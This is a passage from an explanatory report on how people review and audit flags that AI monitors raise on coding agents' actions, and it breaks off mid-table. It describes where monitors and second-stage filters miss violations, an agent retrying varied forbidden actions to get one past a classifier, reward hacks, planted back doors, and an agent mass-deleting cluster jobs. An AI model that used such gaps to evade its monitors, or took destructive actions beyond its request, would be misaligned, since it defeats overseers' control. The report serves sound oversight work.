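
### What the reviewer receives

The reviewer could open the whole log, but a long session can take hours to read. Asif and colleagues instead give their reviewers an evidence packet, which contains:

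- the user's objective and the policy that applies
- the disputed part of the run, with the user's request, the agent's reply, the tool calls and their outputs
- the relevant state before and after, and the difference between them
- the results of the mechanical checks
- two models' labels, their confidence and the reason they disagreed

The state before and after an action is especially useful because it doesn't depend on what the agent reported. In BLINDSPOT, the software checks whether an agent shared a report by looking for the tool call and the resulting change in permissions. The agent's statement that it shared the report does not count as evidence.

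The packet's main weakness is that something has to choose which part of the run is in dispute. In the branch case, a packet that began with the request to clean up would omit the earlier message about the user's own dead branches, which lowered the probability of a violation from 17% to 3.2%. The reviewer would then uphold the flag without knowing the message existed. A packet should therefore include every user message and every permission in force, however early, and a link to the full log.

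Asif and colleagues' template also has no place to list missing evidence. An empty field for tool outputs could mean that the command returned nothing, that the log lost the result, or that the software left it out as irrelevant. The branch reviewer needs to know which of these happened.

### Can a monitor find the right passages?

A company might ask a model to choose the passages for the packet. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested this ability in October with AgentMonBench, a benchmark that has three parts with 100 examples each.

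In SpecGAP, the researchers deleted several requirements from a software project's task document. The monitor had to find behaviour in the code that the remaining document left unspecified. In SilentSwap, they kept the document intact but changed five behaviours in the code, choosing changes that the existing tests didn't detect. For example, a program that should have accepted only exact answers might accept similar ones. The monitor had to find and explain each change.

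FeedbackTrace comes closest to flag review. It uses real coding sessions in which a user objected to one of the agent's decisions. It cuts each session off before the objection, and the monitor must identify the decision the user should check and cite the evidence for it.

Each monitor worked once from the original material and once with an "evidence-grounded behavior graph." Ordinary software builds this graph without using a language model. For an agent's session, it groups each request with the actions and responses that followed, gathers related groups into tasks, and links every item to its source. The monitor then reads the organised version. These are the averages for eight models, on scales from 0 to 1:

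| Test | Identifying the decision or change: original, then graph | Locating the evidence: original, then graph |
|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | 0.35, 0.40 | 0.39, 0.48 |
| SilentSwap | 0.41, 0.44 | 0.41, 0.56 |
| FeedbackTrace | 0.42, 0.47 | 0.51, 0.56 |

The graph helped more with locating evidence than with understanding it. On SilentSwap, GPT-5.6 Sol's score for locating the changed code rose from 0.46 to 0.67, but its score for explaining the change stayed at 0.60. Some scores fell; GPT-5.6 Terra, for example, did slightly worse at identifying the decision in FeedbackTrace and at supporting it with evidence.

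On FeedbackTrace, the evidence score is the share of sessions in which the monitor cited at least one of the passages that human reviewers had approved as evidence. The best monitors with the graph did this in only 61% of sessions, so a packet built from a monitor's citations could quite often omit every approved passage, although other passages might sometimes have served as well. Without the graph, the average score for three of the models fell from 67% in the shortest third of sessions to 42% in the longest third. The graph recovered about 11 points of that drop.

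Models also miss a lot when they investigate a whole incident. In one test, twelve models tried to work out what had happened from the records of a German wiki that OpenAI agents had turned into a message board. Each model's score depended mainly on how many of 38 findings from a human investigation its report covered. The best model averaged about 51%. More time usually helped. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, scored 29% with ten minutes and 49% with two hours.

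Some models found more than they reported. When the designers asked GPT-6 Astra for a longer report, its coverage of the findings rose by six percentage points. A reviewer who uses an AI investigator should therefore ask for a summary, everything it found, and a list of what it searched.

Finding nothing in an incomplete search is also weak evidence that no violation occurred. Suppose an AI investigator would find half of all deleted branches that belonged to colleagues, and never reports one by mistake. If it searches the branch case and finds none, the odds of a violation only halve, from 1:5 to 1:10. The probability of a violation is then 9%, so the flag should still stand.

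### Judging before seeing the monitor's verdict

The packet in BLINDSPOT shows the models' labels alongside the evidence. Because people readily defer to automated advice, the company may prefer to hide the monitor's verdict until the reviewer has recorded their own.

*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Dong Yan, 2026) tested this order with trainee teachers, who read classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. One group answered before seeing an AI recommendation and could then change their answers. Another group saw the recommendation first. Half of the recommendations contained a deliberate mistake.

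| AI recommendation | Judged first: correct final answers | Saw the AI first: correct final answers |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Correct | 65.2% | 66.2% |

Judging before seeing the advice helped considerably when the advice was wrong. When the advice was right, the difference was small and could easily be due to chance. In a queue where 24% of flags are correct, reviewers who behaved like these students would get 56% of cases right if they judged first and 44% if they saw the verdict first.

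The benefit is less certain once we account for the harm from each error. Among 100 flags in that queue, judging first would clear about 12 more false flags, avoiding 12*U* of harm. But if it also made reviewers wrong on an extra 2.6% of the correct flags, the harm from those wrongful reversals would cancel out the benefit. The experiment was too small to rule out a loss of that size. Trainee teachers choosing among four plans and four reasons may also behave quite differently from people reading logs.

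Two other experiments support showing the evidence early. *First Impressions* (2026) reports that AI summaries of product reviews influenced people's ratings more when they came before the reviews than after, while the reviews themselves had the same influence in either position. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* describes a design in which people saw the AI's advice only if it contradicted their own answer. They followed the advice less than people who received it in the usual way, but the two groups' overall performance did not differ significantly. People who saw only contradicting advice kept their mistaken answer about 41% of the time when the advice was correct.

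*Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes hiding the AI's output until the accountant has recorded a conclusion, the main evidence and a confidence level, but treats the effect on harmful reliance as an open question. Reviewers who record a judgment first can also anchor on it.

A further complication is that reviewers know the monitor flagged every case in the queue. The company can hide the score and the reason, and it could mix in some unflagged sessions so that a case's presence in the queue reveals less. The reviewer should still see the monitor's reason before closing the case, because it may contain something they missed or can no longer look up.

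In the branch case, the reviewer would read the rule, the user's messages and the deletion command, and record a first judgment of "hold open, about 3%." The software would reveal the monitor's reason only after the reviewer had recorded that judgment. The reason is that the agent deleted shared branches nobody had asked it to delete. The reviewer would already have considered this, so the estimate would stay at 3%.

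### A checklist for what is missing

Before making that first judgment, the reviewer needs to know what is missing from the packet. A completeness checklist gives the status of each item that a full record would contain and shows whether the item's contents could change the verdict.

| Item | State | Could it change the verdict? | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's messages | Complete | Already counted | None |
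| Permissions in force at the time | Complete | Already counted | None |
| Deletion command | Complete | Already counted | None |
| List of remote branches | Missing, cause unknown | Yes, if it shows a colleague's branch | Ask the hosting service, which needs a day |
| Reports of lost work | Nobody has asked | Yes, one report would raise the probability from 3.2% to about 35% | Ask the team |
| Server's reply to the deletion | Missing | No, the branches are gone | None |
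| Agent's reasoning | Never stored | Probably not, because the rule depends on ownership | None |

Software can complete most of the "State" column. Every tool call should have an output, so software can mark a gap wherever one is missing. It can also tell whether an output was lost from the log or just left out of the packet. Deciding whether an item matters takes more judgment and depends on the rule. For example, the list of branches would not matter under Anthropic's stricter rule on vague clean-up requests.

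A reviewer who is about to dismiss a flag can test that decision by imagining the most damaging thing the missing item could plausibly contain and asking whether it would change the verdict. In the branch case, a colleague's name on the list would easily change it. If the reviewer were about to uphold the flag, they would imagine the most reassuring plausible contents instead.

The checklist is also meant for reviewers who don't realise that their screens leave something out, as may have been true of some of Hossain's volunteers. Nobody seems to have tested whether a checklist would have helped them. A long checklist could make reviews worse if reviewers tick the boxes without thinking, so it should contain only items that matter for the kind of action under review.

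### Verdicts and their meaning

The form should record more than whether the reviewer upholds the flag, reverses it or holds it open. On Asif and colleagues' form, the reviewer answers separate questions about whether they observed a policy violation, whether a technical failure occurred and how confident they are. They can answer "unresolved" to the first question.

They also label a run "indeterminate" when a failure, such as a broken file-sharing service, prevented the agent from reaching any outcome. If a run finished but they are unsure how to interpret it, they send it for further review instead. The branch deletion was a finished action, so the company shouldn't close it as indeterminate just because the list is missing.

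A reviewer may also need to step aside, for instance if they wrote some of the deleted code. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) proposes a standard format for recording such decisions when people and agents work together. The format records an abstention separately from a timeout. An abstention gives the company a reason to find another reviewer, but a timeout might only mean that nobody opened the case.

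To hold the branch case open, the reviewer should name the item they are waiting for, who will supply it, when the wait ends, and which verdict then applies. Otherwise the case can stay open indefinitely, leaving the user's agent under suspicion.

### While the case is open

The company has to decide what the agent may do during the wait. Jarmak recommends specifying whether the pause covers one action, the agent's whole task, a code repository or every agent. Stopping every agent because of twelve branches would do far more harm than necessary. The company could suspend this agent's permission to delete branches on the shared server and let it continue with everything else. The company should also ask colleagues to keep their copies of the branches, since the main danger in waiting is losing those copies.

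The hosting service needs a day to answer, so the reviewer sets the deadline for the following afternoon. If the service doesn't answer by then and the team reports no lost work, the reviewer should reverse the flag. It is still worth asking the team about lost work, because the probability of a violation falls to 0.7% if they report none.

Timeouts matter more when the review happens before the action. Many systems block an action if nobody approves it in time. This is safe only when the delay does little harm and the company can undo its effects.

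| Action waiting for approval | Harm from delay | Harm from a mistaken approval | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting branches on a shared server | Almost none | Colleagues may lose work for good | Block |
| Editing a file on the agent's own branch | The task stalls | Easy to undo | Allow and review later |
| Cancelling a password that has leaked | Grows by the minute | A short interruption | Allow and alert somebody |
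| Shutting down a payment system during a suspected attack | Possibly severe | Possibly severe | Neither default is safe, so call a second person early |

The company should choose these defaults by type of action and not rely on the agent's claim that something is urgent, because an attacker who can plant instructions in a document could also plant a false emergency.

Shahid and colleagues propose short questions with fixed options, a deadline and a default answer. An agent about to clean up branches could ask the user whether to delete local branches, remote branches or both. If the user doesn't reply by the deadline, the agent could delete only the local branches by default. This lets some of the work continue without affecting the branches that the user's colleagues have on the server.

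Approvals also need to expire. Suppose a reviewer approves the deletion of twelve branches on Monday, and a colleague adds new work to one of them on Tuesday. If an agent then deletes the branches on Wednesday, it will destroy work the reviewer never considered. The approval should name the exact version of each branch, so that any change cancels the approval.

Claude Code's auto mode avoids most waiting by returning the denial to the agent with an instruction to look for a safer path and not try to get around the block. A person steps in only after three denials in a row or twenty in total. If the agent is running where it can't ask anyone, the system ends the process.

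This works well for false blocks, because the agent usually loses only one retry. False blocks can repeat, though, since an agent may retry a harmless action that the classifier wrongly blocks each time. Three in a row are therefore more likely than they would be if each had an independent 0.4% chance. The reviewer may find either an agent that keeps attempting something it shouldn't or a classifier that keeps making the same mistake.

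The retries also give a determined agent more chances. At the classifier's measured miss rate of 17%, an agent that tried three versions of a forbidden action would have a 43% chance of getting at least one through, if the classifier judged each version independently. The real figure is probably lower, because the classifier will often block a version similar to one it has already blocked. For actions that could do severe and permanent damage, a company could bring in a human reviewer after the first denial.

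### A second reviewer

The hosting service replies the next morning with a record showing that the user created all twelve branches. That evidence is conclusive, so the reviewer can reverse the flag without a second opinion. If the service had not replied, the company might have wanted another person to agree before clearing the agent.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) used existing data from ten sets of tasks, including medical diagnosis and spotting false news, to test a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case independently. If they agree, their answer is final; otherwise, a second person breaks the tie. This gave the right answer 4.45 percentage points more often than showing the AI's advice to one person.

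The AI in those tasks was right 77% of the time. The procedure was about 10 points more accurate than ordinary advice when the AI was right, and about 12 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. If the same differences held in a queue where only 24% of flags are correct, the procedure would be about 6.5 points less accurate overall than ordinary advice.

Even so, the procedure could do less harm in that queue. Two people would have to disagree with the monitor before a flag was reversed, which would protect correct flags but leave more false ones in place. Among 100 flags, the procedure would prevent about 2.5 wrongful reversals, a gain of 50*U*, and leave about nine more false flags in place, a loss of 9*U*. These figures are only a rough guide, because an AI's mistakes on diagnoses may be harder to recognise than a monitor's false flags.

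Requiring a second reviewer to confirm every reversal can add considerable work. Suppose 100 of 600 flags are correct, and each reviewer wrongly reverses 10% of the correct flags and clears 90% of the false ones. The second reviewer would have to read all 460 of the first reviewer's reversals. If the two made mistakes independently, wrongful reversals would fall from ten to one, while false flags left standing would rise from 50 to 95. If each false flag left standing does harm *U* and each wrongful reversal does 20*U*, total harm would fall from 250*U* to 115*U*.

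Two people reading the same incomplete log will often make the same mistake, so adding a second reviewer would help less than if their errors were independent. The company can save effort by requiring a second reviewer only when the damage is permanent and an item on the checklist is still missing and could change the verdict. The second reviewer should not see the first one's conclusion, for the same reason that the first did not see the monitor's.

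### The written reason

The reviewer closes the branch case with a short entry explaining the reversal. Shahid and colleagues designed their format for cases in which a person edits an agent's work. Their override entry stores the original version, the exact changes, the result, the reviewer's name, the reason, the relevant policies and the time. For a reversed flag, a company could adapt it like this:

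| What to store | Entry in the branch case |
|---|---|
| Original flag | The monitor's version, score and reason |
| Evidence available | The packet, with a digital fingerprint of each document |
| Missing evidence | The list of branches, replaced by the hosting service's record the next day |
| First judgment | Hold open, about 3% |
| Final verdict | Reverse, with the reviewer's name and the time |
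| Reason | The hosting service's record shows that the user created all twelve branches |
| Rule | The ownership rule, in the version that applied that day |
| Source of the disagreement | The monitor lacked a fact |

A digital fingerprint is a short code that software computes from a document, and it changes if anyone edits the document. It lets a later reader check that the evidence is the same, but it can't restore deleted evidence. The draft protocol also keeps its log append-only, so people correct a mistake by adding an entry instead of rewriting an old one. Sensitive documents can stay in separate storage, with only their fingerprints in the log.

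The last row adapts another idea from the protocol, a mark that shows whether the person improved how an agent expressed a decision or replaced the decision. Reviewers also reverse flags for different reasons. If the monitor often lacks a fact, the company can give it better evidence. If it often misapplies a rule, the company can rewrite its instructions. If reviewers think the rule is wrong, the company should reconsider it.

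Shahid and colleagues warn against treating overrides as ground truth, because reviewers can be inconsistent, biased or rushed. The entry should therefore make the reasoning easy to challenge. Unlike "Looks fine", the reason in the table cites a document that a later reader can open and check. Jarmak recommends asking reviewers directly for this kind of answer. For example, a form could have reviewers cite the evidence that the user owned the branches, rather than confirm that they have examined the case.

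Emergencies may justify skipping parts of the procedure. The entry should then record who allowed this, why, what evidence they had and what needs checking afterwards.

### Limits on workload

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agent sessions a day, and its monitor has the error rates from the earlier examples. If 1.9% of sessions contain violations, the monitor would raise about 64 flags a day, which would take 16 hours to review at 15 minutes each. A single reviewer who can spend six hours a day on flags would handle 24 and leave 40, so 800 would be unread after 20 working days. Many would pass their deadlines, and the timeout rules would decide more cases than the reviewer.

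The reviewer could clear the queue by spending less than six minutes on each flag, but would probably make more mistakes. Jarmak cites research by Rosbach and colleagues in which time pressure made pathologists' errors from trusting the AI more severe, though not more frequent. Anthropic's testers also refused fewer dangerous commands after long runs of harmless prompts. Neither result gives a safe number of flags per day, so a company would have to find its own limit by measuring accuracy at different workloads.

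A limit is useful only if the company decides what happens to the flags above it. It can hire more reviewers, improve the monitor, or choose which flags people read. If it chooses, it should favour the flags whose resolution would prevent the most harm, usually those near the reversal threshold with serious consequences. It should report the rest as unreviewed, because counting them as upheld would treat many false flags as confirmed violations, and counting them as reversed would clear violations that nobody examined.

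These limits will be harder to keep as the number of agents grows. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that when agents interact, oversight may become overloaded before people can intervene.

### What the EU AI Act requires

EU law will require parts of this procedure for some systems. The AI Act's rules on logs and human oversight apply to "high-risk" systems. These are either stand-alone systems for purposes such as hiring, assessing credit or law enforcement, or safety components of regulated products such as machinery. An agent that tidies code branches would normally fall outside both groups. A monitor might be covered if an employer meant to use its flags to evaluate the staff who ran the agents, because the Act's list of high-risk systems includes those for monitoring and evaluating workers.

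The four articles that matter most for flag review distinguish the provider, which develops a system or puts it on the market under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it.

| Article | Who must act | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can automatically record events throughout its lifetime |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee it, override or reverse its output, and stop it |
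| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise |
| 26 | Deployer | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months, with the same exception |

Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias. When a system identifies someone by biometrics, such as their face, the article generally requires two competent people to verify the match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

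None of these duties applied to high-risk systems as of December 2026. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2027 for those embedded in products, but the EU postponed both dates with an amending law, Regulation 2026/1744. The law firm Cooley reports that it took effect on 27 July. According to the trade body Leaseurope, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for embedded ones. *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, a notice from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, says the amendments keep the Act's basic approach of setting rules according to risk.

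The Act would not guarantee a complete record even where it applies. Articles 19 and 26 cover only logs that the provider or deployer controls, so they would not require either one to preserve a list held by a separate code-hosting service. A six-month retention period may also be too short. Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off for contractors for eleven months, and the company could recheck the conversations from that period only because it still had them. If it had deleted them after six months, it would have lost those from almost half of the period before discovering the problem.

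## Auditing review decisions when the truth is uncertain

A company still has to check whether its reviewers reach the right verdicts. The reversal rate, the share of flags that reviewers reverse, is the easiest figure to collect, but it doesn't measure accuracy. Suppose 167 of 1,000 flags are correct, the same one-in-six rate as in the branch case. A reviewer who reversed 80% of the flags at random would release about 134 violations. A perfect reviewer would have a similar reversal rate, 83% (833 flags), but release none.

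Appeal figures are hard to interpret for a similar reason. Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June, received about 398,000 appeals and overturned about 42,000 bans, or about 10.6% of those appealed. These figures concern people who use Claude, not actions by AI agents. If every unappealed ban was correct, about 42,000 bans were mistakes, or about 0.4% of the total. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, about 1.2 million were mistakes. People who deserved a ban probably appeal less often, which would bring the number below 1.2 million, but some wrongly banned users will have given up or opened another account instead of appealing. Both estimates assume that Anthropic decided every appeal correctly.

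Anthropic uses automated monitors to check the environments, or sets of practice tasks, on which it trains its models, and people decide whether the flags are right. Anthropic says that in some cases these reviewers wrongly dismissed flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. To choose a sensible standard, a company needs to know roughly how many of its dismissals were wrong.

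### Outcomes that nobody sees

If a company waits to see which verdicts turn out badly, it will learn the outcome of some verdicts far more often than others. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, gives the example of a bank, which finds out whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan. Courts have the same problem with bail, because nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have missed a hearing or committed another crime if released. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that courts' risk-assessment tools are meant to predict those same outcomes.

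A company that relied on complaints to find review errors would hear about some correct flags that were reversed but very few false flags that were upheld, and might wrongly conclude that its reviewers were too lenient. For example, if a reviewer reverses a correct flag on deleted branches, a colleague may eventually notice the missing work and complain. If the reviewer upholds a false flag, an engineer restores the branches and nobody has much reason to ask who owned them. When a monitor blocks a command before it runs, there is no damage to discover in either case.

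Medical researchers call a related problem verification bias. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, explain that researchers often have definitive test results mainly for patients who tested positive on the test under study. A monitor's misses can go uncounted in the same way. In the earlier example, the monitor caught 152 of 190 violations. If the company investigated every flag, but complaints revealed only 8 of the 38 misses, it would calculate a catch rate of 95% instead of 80%.

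A company can recover some of the missing outcomes by comparing reviewers who differ in leniency. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes bail research that compared judges in this way, using cases assigned to them more or less at random. Suppose two reviewers each receive 1,000 flags at random, and the company later learns the truth about every flag they reversed. The strict reviewer reversed 600 flags, 20 of them wrongly, and the lenient one reversed 900, 90 of them wrongly.

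If the lenient reviewer would have reversed every flag that the strict one reversed, the lenient reviewer's 300 extra reversals included about 70 violations, or 23%. That is far above the 4.8% threshold, so the strict reviewer was right to uphold such flags. The comparison provides no evidence about the 100 flags that even the lenient reviewer upheld.

### Weighted audit samples

A more direct remedy is to choose cases at random and investigate them thoroughly. The auditor should sample upheld flags, reversed flags and actions that the monitor never flagged, because each group contains a different kind of error. The sampling rates can differ as long as the auditor knows them. If the auditor checks one reversal in four, each checked reversal counts as four.

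Medical statisticians correct verification bias in much the same way. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes the Begg and Greenes method, which applies the proportions found among patients who had the definitive test to those who didn't. Arifin and Yusof (2025), in *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling*, use weights based on each patient's chance of having the definitive test. Both methods assume that checked and unchecked patients with the same recorded facts are alike. An auditor who picks cases at random within each group doesn't need this assumption, because selection within a group doesn't depend on what the cases are like.

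In this example, agents take 100,000 actions, the monitor flags 1,000 of them, and reviewers reverse 800 of the flags. For now, we assume the auditor can determine the truth in every case.

| Group | Actions | Checked | Each one stands for | Violations found | Estimated violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag upheld | 200 | 100 | 2 | 64 | 128 |
| Flag reversed | 800 | 200 | 4 | 10 | 40 |
| Never flagged | 99,000 | 1,000 | 99 | 1 | 99 |

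Without the weights, the auditor would count 75 violations, 74 of them flagged, and might conclude that the monitor catches 99%. The weighted estimate is about 267 violations, of which the monitor flagged 168, or 63%. Reviewers then reversed 40 of those flags, so the whole system caught 48% of violations. The 40 wrongful reversals are 5% of all reversals but 24% of the correct flags that reached the reviewers. A company that published only the 5% would make its reviewers look much more reliable than they are.

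The bottom row is the least certain, because a single violation accounts for 99 of the 267. The 95% confidence interval for one violation in 1,000 checks runs from about 3 to 550 violations among the unflagged actions, so the monitor's catch rate could be anywhere from 23% to 98%. Cronin and Vickers found that corrections in medicine depend just as heavily on a few cases. In one simulated data set, they varied the number of known misses from 0 to 4, and the corrected AUROC ranged from 0.550, barely better than chance, to 0.852.

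Narrowing the range by checking more actions at random takes a lot of time, since 1,000 checks at 15 minutes each already take 250 hours. Excluding actions that could not have broken the rule takes less. If software can establish that 90,000 of the unflagged actions only read files that the agent was allowed to read, the auditor can spend all 1,000 checks on the other 9,000. With the same 99 violations, the auditor would find about 11, and the range would shrink to roughly 50 to 175. But the software has to prove that the excluded actions were harmless. If the auditor only believes they were, some of the checks must go to those 90,000 actions, and even if 500 checks found no violations, the 90,000 could still contain about 540.

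Reading unflagged activity can also invade people's privacy. Anthropic has raised this concern about human review of traffic that its classifiers did not flag, and says such review is also impractical at the scale of modern AI use. Both objections are weaker when a company reviews a small random sample of its own agents' activity.

For its April 2026 risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic had researchers spend tens of hours reading transcripts from settings, such as training, that Claude models monitored. The researchers chose a substantial minority of the transcripts by methods that didn't depend on a model's scores, such as random sampling and text searches, and saw few important cases that the monitors had missed. Text searches are good for finding misses, but only the randomly sampled transcripts can be used to estimate how many there are.

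An average error rate can also hide a much higher rate among riskier actions. If 690 of the 800 reversals concerned file edits and 110 concerned deletions, the 40 wrongful reversals could be 7 of the edits (1%) and 33 of the deletions (30%). Jarmak recommends comparing human verdicts with the monitor's decisions separately for each risk level and each monitor version.

### Cases the auditor can't settle

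An auditor has more time than the reviewer had but often lacks the same logs. Suppose the auditor finds that 10 of the 200 reversals in the table were wrong and 150 were right, but cannot decide the other 40. The share of wrongful reversals is then between 5%, if all 40 actions were innocent, and 25%, if all 40 were violations.

The auditor could drop the undecided cases and report 10 out of 160, or about 6%. That figure is correct only if the undecided cases are like the settled ones. If agents or operators sometimes lose logs because of what the logs contain, the true figure is higher.

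The bounds may be enough to support a decision. If wrongly upholding a flag does *U* of harm, and wrongly reversing one does 20*U*, then reversing 800 flags does 800*U* of harm when 5% of them are correct, while upholding them all would do 760*U*. When 25% are correct, the figures are 4,000*U* and 600*U*. So even if the undecided cases are counted as favourably to the reviewers as possible, their reversals did slightly more harm than upholding those flags would have done.

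That conclusion could still be wrong because of chance in the sample, since 10 wrong reversals out of 200 are compatible with a true rate as low as 2%, and at that rate reversing would be clearly better. Auditing more cases would reduce this uncertainty, but it would not narrow the gap between 5% and 25%, because about a fifth of the new cases would be undecidable too.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives bounds instead of a single figure for cases where a decision-maker, such as a judge, saw information that is missing from the data. To get a single figure, it has to assume that cases with and without known outcomes are alike after accounting for the recorded facts, and that every kind of case has some chance of a known outcome. The second assumption would fail if, for example, one team's agents never kept any logs.

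The company can narrow the bounds by investigating some of the undecided cases further. It might pick 20 of the 40 at random, obtain records from the hosting service, and find that 4 were violations. The bounds would then be 7% and 17%. Because the company chose the 20 at random, it could also estimate that 8 of the 40 were violations, which gives a wrongful share of 9%.

When no more evidence exists, experts can still estimate how probable a violation was. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) takes this approach to predicting neurological recovery, where the treatment decision can prevent anyone from learning whether a patient would have recovered. It applies standard accuracy measures to patients with known outcomes and uses expert estimates for the rest. An auditor should also report the two groups separately,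 so that readers can see how much of the result depends on expert estimates.

The audit should also distinguish wrong verdicts from bad decisions. A reviewer who reverses flags at a 3.2% probability of violation will be wrong about once in 31 cases, even if every decision is sensible. Auditors can allow for this by using the probabilities that reviewers write down. If the estimates for the 200 audited reversals averaged 3%, the auditor should expect about six violations. Ten or more would occur by chance about 8% of the time, so finding that many would be a reason to audit more cases before blaming anybody.

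### Agreement between reviewers

When the truth is hard to establish, how often reviewers agree is a poor substitute for measuring their accuracy. Two reviewers who reverse every flag agree 100% of the time and release all 167 violations. Two who each reverse 80% of flags at random, without reading anything, agree 68% of the time. Two who are each right 90% of the time, with independent mistakes, agree only 82% of the time.

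Some researchers have nevertheless used agreement to fill in missing outcomes, for example by treating a case as negative when several decision-makers consistently rejected it. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) tested a method that combines expert agreement with observed outcomes, using simulations that varied how much bias the experts shared. The method performed best in every case except one, which the paper calls its failure mode. Shared bias is a danger for flag review too. If every reviewer believes that "clean up old branches" covers the shared server, they will agree on the wrong verdict, and their answers won't reveal the mistake.

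People can agree with each other even when they have little experience of the truth, as a study of airport screeners shows. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate X-ray images of bags that contained a threat. The screeners agreed closely about whether each scenario was realistic, with a reliability of 0.84 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But they rarely see a real bomb, and the researchers note that screeners may not know precisely what one looks like on an X-ray.

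Disagreement between reviewers is more informative than agreement, because when two reviewers give opposite verdicts on the same flag, one of them must be wrong. If they disagree on 20% of flags, their average error rate is at least 10%. A company can use these disagreements to find rules that need clearer wording.

### Seeded cases

The images that the screeners rated came from threat image projection, a system that many countries require at airports. It inserts a pre-recorded X-ray image of a weapon or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag and records whether the screener notices. The screener learns the result afterwards, which is feedback the job otherwise lacks. At the airport in the study, screeners caught 88% of the projected threats. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who fall below a minimum detection rate to retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

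In the same way, a company can seed its review queue with cases whose answers it already knows. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) propose that companies plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden back door, throughout agents' activity and measure the share that both the monitors and the people miss. They note that US clinical laboratories already have to process samples whose results the regulator's testers know but the laboratory doesn't.

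Apollo has run such tests on Anthropic's and OpenAI's automated reviewers, but we found no published tests of the people who review flags. Anthropic used a similar idea to study testers who approved dangerous commands, but those testers were answering ordinary permission prompts.

A company could test reviewers on incomplete records by reusing closed cases with some of the evidence removed. For example, it could take a deletion that the hosting service's record showed to be a violation, change the names, remove the list of branches and return the flag to the queue. No reviewer could be certain about such a case, and holding it open may be the best response. Over many cases, though, the company can count how often reviewers reverse correct flags, uphold false ones or ask for the missing list. The test needs to include false flags as well as violations, because otherwise a reviewer who upheld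 everything would get a perfect score.

The software should reveal that a case was seeded as soon as the reviewer decides, so that nobody suspends a real user's agent over an invented violation. The company must also exclude seeded cases when it calculates the monitor's precision.

A single reviewer may judge too few seeded violations for the test to measure their error rate precisely. A reviewer who wrongly reversed 5 of 50 would have a measured error rate of 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 22%. At two seeded violations a day, reaching 50 would take five working weeks. The results will usually be more reliable for a team than for an individual.

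Seeding also makes violations more common in the queue. If 1.6% of flags are correct, adding one seeded violation for every 19 real flags would raise the share of correct flags to about 6.5%. Since people miss fewer targets when targets are more common, the reviewers should become more accurate. This benefit lasts as long as the seeding continues, but the measured error rate may be lower than the rate in a queue without seeding.

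The most serious weakness is that seeded cases may not resemble real violations. Screeners judged 34% of the airport images unrealistic, either because the threat looked out of place or because no terrorist would have hidden it there. They judged 65% unrealistic when the system projected a threat onto loose items in a tray, but 8% when it projected one into a bag. Assuming the screeners caught every unrealistic threat, they caught only about 82% of the others. Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the hit rate probably overstates how often screeners would catch real threats. The hit rate is still useful for comparing screeners, because those who do better on projected threats also do better on a separate certification test.

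The known cases used to test an AI monitor may be easier to detect than the rest. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's training monitor reliably detected around 90% of the known reward hacks it was tested on. Hacks usually become known because a person or system noticed them, so the monitor may do worse on undiscovered hacks.

Another test at Anthropic shows that a few planted cases can mislead. In Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents, a second stage discards 95% of the flags from one monitor and passes the most worrying cases to people. Anthropic planted five transcripts from an internal exercise in a day's traffic, and the second stage passed on four. But when Mythos Preview accidentally mass-deleted jobs on a computing cluster in two incidents, the monitor flagged both and the second stage passed on neither. Anthropic thinks this was probably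 because the second stage concentrates on more dangerous kinds of behaviour. The test with planted transcripts had not revealed that this stage would drop a clear violation of what the user wanted.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI publish

People outside Anthropic and OpenAI have to rely on the figures the companies choose to release. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a 2026 paper by a fellow at the research organisation GovAI, argues that these figures are not enough to judge whether the monitoring works. Both companies test their monitors with synthetic attacks, invented transcripts of harmful actions a model might take. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts, but later filters can discard flagged transcripts before anyone reads them. The paper also gives little weight to OpenAI's comparison of its monitor's flags with employees' own reports.

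Anthropic did run a test with five transcripts, so the first of these criticisms is slightly too strong, but five are far too few. If four of five get through, the true rate could be anywhere from about 28% to 99%. Anthropic also says it regularly changes the filters without measuring how many real problems the new versions drop.

GovAI recommends five measures, which together cover the whole path from an agent's action to a person's response.

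| Stage | Recommended measure | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
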